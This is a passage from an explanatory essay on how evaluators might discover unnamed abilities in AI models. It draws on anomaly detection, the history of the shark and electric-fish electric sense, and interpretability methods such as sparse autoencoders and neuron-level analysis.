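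Running a model on 16,108 rated questions gives its ability level on each scale. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. A second program, called an assessor, learns to predict a particular model's probability of success from a task's demands. Zhou and colleagues report that these predictions are better than those of rival methods, especially on new kinds of task.

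They built the system to predict performance, but its errors could also be used to look for unknown abilities. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model succeeds on task $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of success. One unexpected success means little. For a group $G$ of similar tasks, an evaluator can calculate

$$z = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} (y_i - p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in G} p_i (1 - p_i)}},$$

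which compares the surplus of successes with the variation that chance would produce if the tasks were independent. For example, if the model has a 5% chance on each of 200 tasks, it should solve about 10, give or take 3. If it solves 40, $z$ is nearly 10 and somebody should investigate.

The investigation would first check ordinary explanations. The model may have seen the answers in training, the questions may be easy to guess, or the language model that rated the tasks may have overestimated their difficulty. Zhou and colleagues already rate how unusual tasks are and how hard their answers are to guess, partly to catch the first two problems.

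This detector would work best for an ability that helps with a few odd tasks. If an unnamed ability helped with many tasks, it would raise the model's measured levels on the named scales. The assessor would then predict the extra successes, and the ability would show up as a high score for, say, logical reasoning instead of as an anomaly. The scales are all named in human terms. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses 16 of them, lists categories such as verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and social knowledge. Zhou and colleagues drew on a century of research into human abilities and chose the scales so that people could understand the results.

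A task can also demand an ability that the scales omit. A rater who overlooked it would rate the task as undemanding, and the assessor would predict success. A model with the ability would then succeed as expected, and only the failures of other models would be surprising. Evaluators should therefore also examine unexpected failures, particularly when two models have similar profiles but only one can do the task.

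### What users find

Developers also learn what a model can do by releasing it. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) collects examples from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI at the time and now runs Anthropic, recalled the company's surprise during training that the model could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei thought that some abilities are discovered only after a million people have used a model, and worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

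People took even longer to discover chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. It often improves answers, but researchers found it well after OpenAI had developed GPT-3. Having many users doesn't help much in finding such a technique until one of them tries it and tells others.

A developer can also search for surprising abilities without waiting for users to post about them. Software can sort conversations into groups of similar requests, and the developer can look for groups that no benchmark covers or in which the model does better than predicted. OpenAI would probably have found the JavaScript websites quickly this way. But the method finds only what users already do, and only after release, when a dangerous ability may already have caused harm. Users also tend to ask for things that people want and can recognise when they get them.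 OpenAI could have tested for Italian, Python and websites, for example, if somebody had thought of it.

### Abilities that leave no anomaly

An ability that no task calls on doesn't change any score, so it leaves no unexplained performance to investigate. More users or better predictions would not help evaluators find it. The X-ray networks show that an ability can leave scores unchanged even when the information is present on every run.

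Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined six networks not trained to predict race. A simple readout of the networks' activations distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing the part of the activations that such a readout relies on lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read from the activations, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, about twelve times as much.

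The race signal was not fully removed. A more complex readout could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91, and diagnosis might depend on what was left. The result also weakens the suspicion that led Gichoya and colleagues to their study, because diagnostic accuracy still differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, far more than removing the race signal could account for.

The small drop is the more worrying number for someone looking for unknown abilities, because an evaluator who studied only the networks' diagnoses would have had almost no sign that the networks carried information about race. Kim and colleagues found that information by training a readout on race labels, which they could do only because they already had the concept of race.

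## How the electric sense was found from unexplained organs and matched objects

By 1800 a few naturalists knew that bats need their ears to steer in the dark, but not what the ears were picking up. In sharks and rays, anatomists had found an elaborate set of organs in the skin but didn't know what the organs were for. Biologists didn't establish that these organs sense electric fields until the 1960s and early 1970s. Some of the evidence came from the organs themselves, and the rest came from fish that behaved oddly near metal or steered well without seeing where they were going.

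### The ampullae of Lorenzini

Every shark has small pores on its snout, about 150 in a Port Jackson shark and up to 3,000 in a scalloped hammerhead. A jelly-filled canal runs under the skin from each pore to a bulb of sensory cells called an ampulla. Stenonis described the organs in 1664 and Lorenzini in 1678, and biologists named them after Lorenzini (Newton, Gill and Kajiura, *Electroreception in marine fishes*, 2019).

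Physiologists began testing ideas about what the ampullae do in the twentieth century. George Parker, who would later give metal rods to catfish, suggested in 1909 that they respond to mechanical disturbance. Others argued for temperature in the 1930s and for salinity in 1962. These proposals were reasonable, because the ampullae do respond to all three. But each experimenter had applied a familiar kind of stimulus and shown only that the ampullae can react to it.

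R. W. Murray had also favoured a mechanical function before he reported in 1960 that the ampullae respond to weak electric fields. Adrianus Kalmijn (1971) reports in *The Electric Sense of Sharks and Rays* that when Murray switched a field of 1 to 2 microvolts per centimetre (µV/cm) on or off, the firing rate of the most sensitive nerve fibres changed by 10%. A 1.5-volt battery would produce a uniform field of 1 µV/cm if its terminals were connected to plates 15 kilometres apart.

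Lorenzini could not have guessed this, since nobody had a theory of electricity in 1678, but later biologists could have. Keeley notes that the physiologist Johannes Müller hypothesised an electric sense as early as the 1830s. The anatomy was also a clue, because the jelly conducts electricity about as well as seawater while the canal walls resist it, so each canal resembles an insulated wire leading from the pore to the sensory cells. Waltman published measurements of these electrical properties in 1966, six years after Murray had given people a reason to measure them.

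### Choosing among several effective stimuli

Murray's result added a possible function for the ampullae but ruled none out. *Bioelectric Fields in Sea Water and the Function of the Ampullae* notes that the recordings did not settle what the organ was for, because the ampullae were also very sensitive to heat and responded to weak mechanical stimuli.

It is tempting to choose the stimulus to which the organ is most sensitive, but nobody can compare a microvolt directly with a degree of warmth. One solution is to compare each stimulus with its own strength in nature:

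$$r = \frac{\text{strength the animal meets in nature}}{\text{weakest strength that produces a response}}$$

If $r$ is below 1 for a stimulus, the animal never encounters enough of it for the organ to detect it.

The weakest electric field that appears to affect an animal depends on which response the investigator measures. Kalmijn reports that swimming sharks fled from fields of roughly 1 to 10 µV/cm. Resting sharks contracted their eyelids at 0.1 µV/cm, and a ray's heartbeat slowed at 0.01 µV/cm. An investigator who waited for an animal to flee would have put the threshold at least a hundred times too high.

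Tidal currents in the English Channel produce fields of up to 0.25 µV/cm, so for a ray's heartbeat $r$ is 25. A ray can also detect the field of a living flatfish, which slowed a ray's heart from 5 to 10 centimetres away. But Kalmijn said he did not know whether sharks and rays use tidal fields. An animal may detect something in nature and ignore it, so the investigator also has to show that the animal uses the information.

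Showing that the organ produces the response is also not enough to establish what the organ is for. Dijkgraaf and Kalmijn cut the nerves to some of the ampullae in sharks. Kalmijn reported in *Electro-perception in Sharks and Rays* (1966) that the head became insensitive to weak electrical stimuli where those ampullae open. This is good evidence that sharks detect electricity with their ampullae, but the ampullae could still have been organs for sensing heat that responded to electricity as a side effect. Keeley argues more generally in *Fixing content and function in neurobiological systems* (1999) that no single field of biology can settle what a sense organ is for.

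### Catfish, sharks and bits of metal

In 1917, Parker and van Heusen had approached the problem by observing how blindfolded catfish reacted to metal rods. The fish turned towards a rod and often nibbled it when little metal was exposed to the water, but swam away when much was exposed.

The experimenters then replaced the rod with two electrodes 2 centimetres apart. The catfish approached and nibbled at a current of slightly less than 1 microampere (µA, a millionth of an ampere), and swam away at 1 µA or more. Current alone reproduced both reactions to the rod, so it was very probably their cause. But the experimenters had not found an organ dedicated to sensing current, so the taste buds remained a possible explanation. They also knew of no natural use for the response, since metal rods matter little to a catfish in a river.

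Catfish have an electric sense, but biologists did not identify its receptors experimentally until the late 1960s. In 1971, Kalmijn still considered its purpose in catfish a matter of speculation.

Dijkgraaf saw something similar in a blindfolded shark in 1935. It recoiled from a rusty steel wire several centimetres away, but reacted to a glass rod only when the rod touched its skin. By analogy with the catfish, he suspected that the shark was sensing electric currents. According to American Scientist's *The Discovery of the Shark's Electric Sense* (2022), he seems to have set the observation aside as a curiosity. About 25 years later, he and Kalmijn tested the explanation and found it was correct.

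### Pots that differed only inside

Around 1950 the Cambridge zoologist Hans Lissmann received an African fish called *Gymnarchus niloticus*. Time's *Two-Way Fish* reported that it avoided obstacles even when swimming backwards. Electrodes in its tank picked up regular electrical pulses, and the fish fled when Lissmann dipped the ends of a copper wire into the water. In *Continuous Electrical Signals from the Tail of a Fish* (1951), he asked whether the electric organ in the fish's tail might help it detect nearby objects.

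The sense resembles echolocation but uses electricity instead of sound. The fish surrounds itself with an electric field. An object that conducts better or worse than the water distorts the field, which changes the pattern of voltages along the fish's skin.

In *The Mechanism of Object Location in Gymnarchus niloticus and Similar Fish*, Lissmann and Machin (1958) swept a magnet past the outside of the tank and calculated that the fish responded to about 0.03 µV/cm. A fish that sensitive would detect the small currents that Parker and van Heusen had found around metal, so Lissmann's observation that it fled from the copper wire was poor evidence that it could locate objects. Before testing that ability, Lissmann and Machin decided to trust only experiments with no metal touching the water.

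As it swam, *Gymnarchus* might still have been detecting objects through changes in water pressure, as many fish do, or through the voltages that arise when water flows through the Earth's magnetic field. Both effects depend on an object's shape but not on how well it conducts electricity, so a fish relying on them could not tell apart two objects of the same shape. If *Gymnarchus* used its own electric field, it should be able to tell them apart when they conduct differently. It should also confuse objects that differ inside but distort the field equally.

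The test objects were porous filter pots 15 centimetres long. The fish learned to take food from behind a pot of aquarium water and to leave it alone behind a pot of paraffin wax, because the experimenters chased it away if it tried. Then they changed the contents without any further training:

- The fish refused food when the pot held air or distilled water, both of which conduct badly.
- It also refused when the pot held aquarium water with a wide glass tube inside. Since the water was the same, the fish could not have been tasting a difference.
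- It accepted food when the pot held a solution of potassium chloride or acetic acid that conducted about as well as aquarium water, although the chemistry was quite different.

With more training, the fish could tell aquarium water from a mixture containing 25% distilled water. It could also just barely detect a glass tube 2 millimetres wide through the pot's centimetre-thick wall. The fish took the food in 80% of trials with water alone and in 54% with the tube, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance over 318 trials. With a tube 0.8 millimetres wide, the figures were 71% and 66%, which is no evidence over 96 trials that the fish detected the tube.

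### What the fish confused

Lissmann and Machin needed a way to calculate which objects ought to seem the same to the fish. For a cylinder of radius $a$ and conductivity $\sigma$, in water of conductivity $\sigma_0$, they defined a quantity they called imprimence:

$$I = a^2\,\frac{\sigma_0 - \sigma}{\sigma_0 + \sigma}.$$

Imprimence measures how strongly an object distorts a field, regardless of the object's position. A glass cylinder conducts almost nothing, so its imprimence is $a^2$. A wider cylinder of slightly diluted water can have the same imprimence, because its greater width makes up for its smaller difference in conductivity from the surroundings.

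Researchers trained a fish to accept a pot with a narrow glass tube and refuse one with a wider tube. They then introduced pots of diluted water, which the fish had not encountered during this training.

| Contents of the pot | Imprimence (cm²) | Fish's response |
|---|---|---|
| Glass tube, 0.9 cm wide | 0.2 | Accepted (trained) |
| 75% aquarium water | 0.2 | Accepted |
| 50% aquarium water | 0.5 | Accepted |
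| Glass tube, 1.5 cm wide | 0.6 | Refused (trained) |
| 40% aquarium water | 0.7 | Refused |

The fish sorted diluted water and glass tubes on a single scale, the one the theory predicted. This is stronger evidence than if the fish had only told two more things apart. Many hypotheses allow a fish to tell wax from water, but few predict that it will treat a glass tube and a weak mixture as the same. Similarly, people see a suitable mixture of red and green light as identical to pure yellow light, which shows that the eye does not measure each wavelength separately.

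Lissmann and Machin concluded that the fish cannot distinguish objects with equal imprimence, which goes slightly beyond their evidence. They had rewarded it for separating narrow tubes from wide ones, and it may have noticed other differences that didn't matter for getting food. To show that it couldn't tell a tube from a mixture, they would have had to train it on that choice and find that it failed to learn.

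They were more suspicious of accidental signals. The wooden screws holding the pot sometimes squeaked, which could make a hesitating fish dash for the food. After fixing the screws, they ran trials in which one person loaded the pot behind a screen and another, who didn't know which tube was inside, tried to identify it from the fish's behaviour. The second person was right 12 times out of 13.

To test whether the theory was also physically possible, Machin built a model in a shallow tank of tap water, with two carbon rods in place of the electric organ and 25 silver-tipped wires in place of receptors around the nose. The model detected a large insulating object a few centimetres away, and the changes it registered had roughly the shape that he and Lissmann had calculated. But it missed small and distant objects that *Gymnarchus* found easily, and Lissmann and Machin admitted that its errors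 were too large for it to be of much value.

They also estimated that the faintest detectable object would change the current in a single receptor by less than the random electrical noise. But if the fish averaged the input from about 5,000 receptors over a quarter of a second, the signal would be distinguishable from the noise.

Lissmann and Machin could still only guess that the receptors were small organs in the skin with jelly-filled canals. In 1961 Theodore Bullock and colleagues recorded nerve activity in other weakly electric fish. Keeley recounts that the nerves responded when a conducting or insulating object passed nearby, but not significantly to a brush on the skin or weak water currents. Kalmijn suspected that sharks sense electricity with their ampullae of Lorenzini, partly because the ampullae resembled the organs Lissmann had suspected.

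### Kalmijn's buried flatfish

Sharks do not have electric organs, so they can't locate objects as *Gymnarchus* does. Kalmijn suspected that they find prey by the weak electric fields that all living fish produce. He kept small-spotted catsharks and thornback rays in plastic wading pools, with no metal parts that could generate currents, and used a little fish juice to start them searching. He counted a half-hour run as positive only if the animals made at least twenty well-aimed responses that two observers both accepted, and as negative only if they made no definite responses.

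He changed the signals that reached the animals from their prey, which was usually a plaice, a flatfish that hides under sand. Unlike the bat researchers, he did not disable any of the animals' senses.

| Test object | Sharks' response | Explanation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plaice under sand | Turned sharply towards it from up to 15 cm and dug it up | None: this is the behaviour to explain |
| Plaice in an agar chamber under sand | Same turn from the same distance | Sight |
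| Pieces of whiting in the chamber | Ignored the chamber and searched at its outlet tube | Smell |
| Plaice in the chamber, covered with plastic film | No response | Movement of the water |
| Two buried electrodes carrying a weak current | Dug at the electrodes | Any cue except electricity |
| The same electrodes, with whiting 5 cm away | Usually dug at the electrodes, often missing the food | Electricity as only a minor aid to smell |

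Kalmijn made the agar, a jelly, with seawater so that it would conduct current as seawater does. To check this, he passed 120 µA between electrodes with and without the chamber over them, and the field did not differ by more than his measurement error of 3%. Water flowing through the chamber carried most of any scent out through a tube. The sharks hardly noticed the tube's outlet when a live plaice was inside the chamber, and they ignored the chamber when it was empty.

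The film was so thin, about a hundredth of a millimetre, that it could hardly have muffled vibrations much more than the stiffened agar roof already did, but it blocked electric current almost completely. A chamber with film and one without were therefore a matched pair, like Lissmann's pots. The film would also have blocked any scent seeping through the roof, so Kalmijn still needed the whiting to separate smell from electricity.

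After four steps Kalmijn had excluded sight, smell and mechanical disturbance, which left electricity. Spallanzani had been in much the same position when he ruled out the senses he knew of and proposed a sixth. Kalmijn warned that, without more direct evidence, a conclusion reached by elimination "may indicate only a limitation of the human imaginative faculty".

Kalmijn passed a current of 4 µA between electrodes buried in the sand, which produced a field about as strong as a plaice's. The sharks and rays tried to dig the electrodes out in all three runs with a steady current. They did the same in all three runs with a current alternating once a second, although Kalmijn considered this a poor imitation of a plaice. In three runs with the current off, they ignored the electrodes.

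Kalmijn only then called the ampullae electroreceptors and credited the animals with an electric sense. In *A Biological Function for Electroreception in Sharks and Rays*, Hopkins considers this natural use the missing piece in Parker and van Heusen's work. This use also meets Keeley's last condition about as well as behavioural evidence can, though it doesn't show that the sense is used only for hunting. American Scientist describes later work in which shark embryos still in their eggs stopped moving when they detected an electric field, which probably hides them from predators.

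### Matched inputs for a model

An evaluator can make matched pairs for a language model far more easily than Lissmann could for a fish. Two prompts can be identical except for one word, with no accidental physical cue, such as a squeaking screw, to tell them apart. Betley and colleagues made this kind of contrast when they used insecure code with and without the explanation that it was for a security course.

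Elimination carries over less well to AI evaluation. Kalmijn could work through the few kinds of signal that might reach a shark from a buried flatfish. Evaluators have no similar list for text, so excluding ten possible patterns gives them no reason to settle on an eleventh. They can still use the electrode test, which doesn't require a complete list. They build an input that contains the suspected cue and as little else as possible, then check whether the behaviour returns.

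Confusions may be even more useful when nobody has a candidate explanation. A program could search for pairs of inputs that look quite different to people but get the same response from a model. Whatever the two inputs have in common is a clue to what the model is measuring, and an evaluator can collect such pairs before having a name for that property. Lissmann and Machin already had a name and a formula, so their experiment shows that confusions can confirm a theory but only suggests that they could lead to one.

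The doubt about the fish's confusions also applies to models, because a model can give two inputs the same answer while still representing the difference between them. The chest X-ray networks that Kim and colleagues studied carried information about race that they barely used in their diagnoses. An evaluator can look for such differences in the activations, but a part of a network may respond to several things, as the ampullae do, and the first one the evaluator tests may not be the one that matters.

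## Finding unnamed features inside a neural network

An investigator can describe the internal parts of a neural network before asking what each one does. Anatomists studied the ampullae of Lorenzini in this order, describing them almost three centuries before anyone knew what they were for. Unlike writing a benchmark, this approach doesn't require a list of abilities, so the catalogue can include a part for an ability nobody has thought of, as long as the cataloguing method detects that part.

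A neural network contains only long lists of numbers, so the investigator has to decide what counts as a part. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a unit that combines many incoming numbers into one. In a language model, the neurons are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each block adds its output to the residual stream, which carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer.

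Many neurons looked like poor candidates for features because they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons' activity. Only two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore use far more directions than it has neurons without mixing them up much.

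A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that represents some property of the input or the planned output. If features overlap, an investigator has to separate them before studying them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A popular tool for finding unnamed features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the method assumes a large collection of text covers many concepts but any one sentence contains only a few.

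*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) sets out the simplest version. The investigator records an activation $h$, a list of numbers, while the model processes some text. An encoder turns it into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

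ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $h$, so the middle layer could simply copy the activation. A penalty prevents this by making it expensive to have many units active:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

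The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, which the investigator chooses. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the strongest few units on each input.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three units. Each unit multiplies the two numbers by the matching numbers in its own direction vector, adds the products and subtracts a threshold.

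| Unit | Direction | Match with (3, 4) | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Only unit 3 is active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 4.5 and gets (2.7, 3.6). With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is

$$(3 - 2.7)^2 + (4 - 3.6)^2 + 4.5 = 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.$$

Units 1 and 2 could rebuild the activation perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 7. Training therefore favours using unit 3 alone. It also favours a strength slightly below 5 for that unit, because a strength of 5 would copy the activation perfectly but give a higher loss, of 5.

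If the autoencoder had only units 1 and 2, it would have described the same activation as two features instead of one. A single activation isn't enough to determine which description is right. The autoencoder learns features that give short descriptions across a huge number of activations, and which features it learns depends partly on how many units it has.

Nobody supplies labels. After training, the investigator collects the texts that activate a unit most strongly and looks for what they share, usually with a language model's help. Peng and colleagues describe a unit that activates on English sentences about Byzantine art and on French and Spanish sentences about the Eastern Roman Empire. Other units from the same research respond to symptoms of meningitis, to things that end in "it" and to the idea that everything is bigger in Texas.

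### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did not outperform simpler tools. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using the autoencoders' features did no better than those using the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting 500 concepts, and four simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders. One was simply asking a language model whether the concept was in the text.

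Wu and colleagues also tried to make a model talk about a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by turning up the matching feature. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model both worked better. In response to results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues reply that the researchers had named the concept in advance in all of these tests. A tool that lists concepts has no advantage there. The reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a classifier with access to the original should do at least as well. Models are also trained extensively to follow instructions, so a prompt works very well for making them mention the Golden Gate Bridge. But writing a prompt, or labeling examples for a classifier, requires already knowing which concept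 to ask for.

They support the other half of their argument with cases in which researchers used an autoencoder to discover concepts. In one, Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on a news headline. They trained an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, kept the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than several methods without an autoencoder, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

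Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, one unit for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme by changing the activations in further experiments. When a model added 36 and 59, they found one unit for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. Together, these give 95.

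Discovery also tolerates errors better than detection does. If a feature misses half the headlines that contain a concept, it is a poor detector. But it may still suggest the concept to an investigator, who can then label the headlines directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks.

The explanation of the poor results is convincing, but the evidence in favor of autoencoders is weaker. Only the headline study compared an autoencoder with other ways to produce a list of concepts. The couplet and sum examples show that the method can work, but another way of listing the network's parts might have revealed the same things.

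"Unknown" can also mean, more mildly, that a researcher knows a concept but not that it is relevant. Peng and colleagues say that a researcher may be very familiar with surprise, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks. An evaluator in that position only has to think of looking for it. Peng and colleagues measure how well a description fits a feature by having a language model mark which texts contain the described concept, then comparing its marks with the feature's activity. An investigator looking for a concept with no name should probably begin with features that have a consistent effect on the model but for which every description scores badly.

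An autoencoder can also leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in a series of short online posts titled *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its original activations. With the best autoencoders of the time, it usually did only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Later autoencoders may lose less, but an unfamiliar ability could easily be in what they leave out.

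### Fine detail on one side

Researchers found one surprising structure without an autoencoder, by going through the early layers of an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen neurons in one layer that respond when a patch of an image has fine detail on one side and broad, smooth patterns on the other. The researchers would not have predicted these neurons, which they contrast with curve detectors, a type of neuron that biologists had already found in animals and that has an obvious use in vision.

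To find out what the neurons respond to, the researchers started from random noise and had a program change the pixels to make a neuron as active as possible. They then looked at the photographs that activated it most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the head of a hummingbird, but some had no object boundary. They also made artificial patterns and rotated them. Each neuron responded most strongly to a small range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle.

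The weights showed that each of these detectors combines the same two groups of inputs, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, in a different arrangement.

The researchers asked what the detectors are for only after this. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. A change from sharp to blurred is a good sign that one object has ended and another has begun. The researchers also found similar detectors in three other networks, all about a third of the way through, so the detectors are unlikely to be an accident of one network.

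Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report something similar in mice. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any image. This let them run far more tests than they could on a live mouse. For each neuron, a program searched for 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of the neuron's highest predicted response. When the researchers showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of their level for the best image.

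For many neurons, one part of the 20 images had the same pattern throughout, while the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the part that varied had the finer detail. The researchers then filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with artificial stripes. In the stand-in network, 99% of the neurons preferred an image that included a boundary.

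The mouse neurons only partly resemble InceptionV1, because they need a fixed pattern on one side and tolerate shifts on the other. But the method is useful for finding features that have no name. Unlike Lissmann and Machin, Ding and colleagues had no formula to predict the confusions, so they collected the confusions first and found the two-part pattern in them. They also checked that the mouse's visual cortex as a whole could tell the images apart. Its median accuracy was 80%, so the mouse could probably see the differences.

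### Addition by rotation

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which points in the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

A network can do this with sines and cosines. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and an angle $\omega$ per step,

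$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b),$$

and a matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\omega(a + b - c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

If the network uses only one angle, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as high. At 30 degrees per step, for example, 2 o'clock, the right answer, scores 1, and 1 and 3 o'clock both score 0.87. If the network adds a second set of scores at 150 degrees per step, 1 and 3 o'clock each get −0.87 in that set, so their totals drop to zero, while the total for 2 o'clock rises to 2. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combined several angles in this way.

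Nobody had programmed the network to use this method or given it any information about angles. The researchers noticed the method because numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input increased. They could interpret the waves because mathematicians had already developed trigonometry.

### Counting characters along a curve

Language models can write text in lines of a fixed width, as in old emails and computer code. This is easy for a person who can see the page, but a model receives only tokens, which vary in length. For example, if the Gettysburg Address is written with at most 40 characters per line, "Four score and seven years ago our" uses 34. The next word, "fathers", needs eight more, including the space before it, so it has to go on the next line.

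Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. They first trained readouts for quantities they thought the model would need, but made little progress. They later realised that the quantities the model represents cleanly were different from the ones they had been looking for. A dictionary of 10 million features gave them a starting point, which is good evidence for Peng and colleagues' argument.

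Ten of these features track how far along the line the model is. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and those further along cover wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that are each active when an animal is in a particular location.

The ten features turned out to be parts of a single structure. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points in a high-dimensional space. The points lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have made nearby counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would have taken up 150 dimensions.

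The model represents the width of the line on a similar curve. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. This produces a strong signal when, for example, only a few characters remain. Several heads with different offsets give a more precise estimate of the remaining space, which the model combines with the length of the word it is about to write.

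Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else. The researchers also replaced the count at the end of a 42-character line with the average activations for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

A straight-line readout predicts the character count almost perfectly, accounting for 98.5% of its variation, so an investigator who already had the concept of a character count could have stopped there and missed the curve. The dictionary broke the curve into ten pieces, and people had to notice that the pieces belonged together. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They could reconstruct the curve because the count is a familiar quantity that they could measure for any text, and they expect the approach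 to be much harder for concepts without an obvious scale.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. It reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines, and that automatic descriptions of the position features sometimes fail.

### Neurons or directions

By autumn 2026, the reason for building dictionaries was in dispute. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence came from a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

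Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier language model.

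Much of the difference comes from better tools, but some comes from how investigators define one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic, but Cammarata, who watched it develop during training, calls it one job with offshoots. The estimate also depends on how much weak activity the investigator includes, and Cammarata presents it as a rough guide.

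In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model, which each process only some tokens, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a separate model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons that they consider genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders.

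Neurons may have seemed confusing partly because researchers looked only at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John", which explains why it is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

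A neuron looks polysemantic when an investigator can't see what its triggers have in common, which may be because the investigator lacks the concept that unites them. A dictionary that splits such a neuron into several features could hide that concept. But it's easy to invent a connection between any two things. The "John" explanation is better than an invented connection because it comes from the neuron's output, which Shone and Dunlap could measure separately from its triggers.

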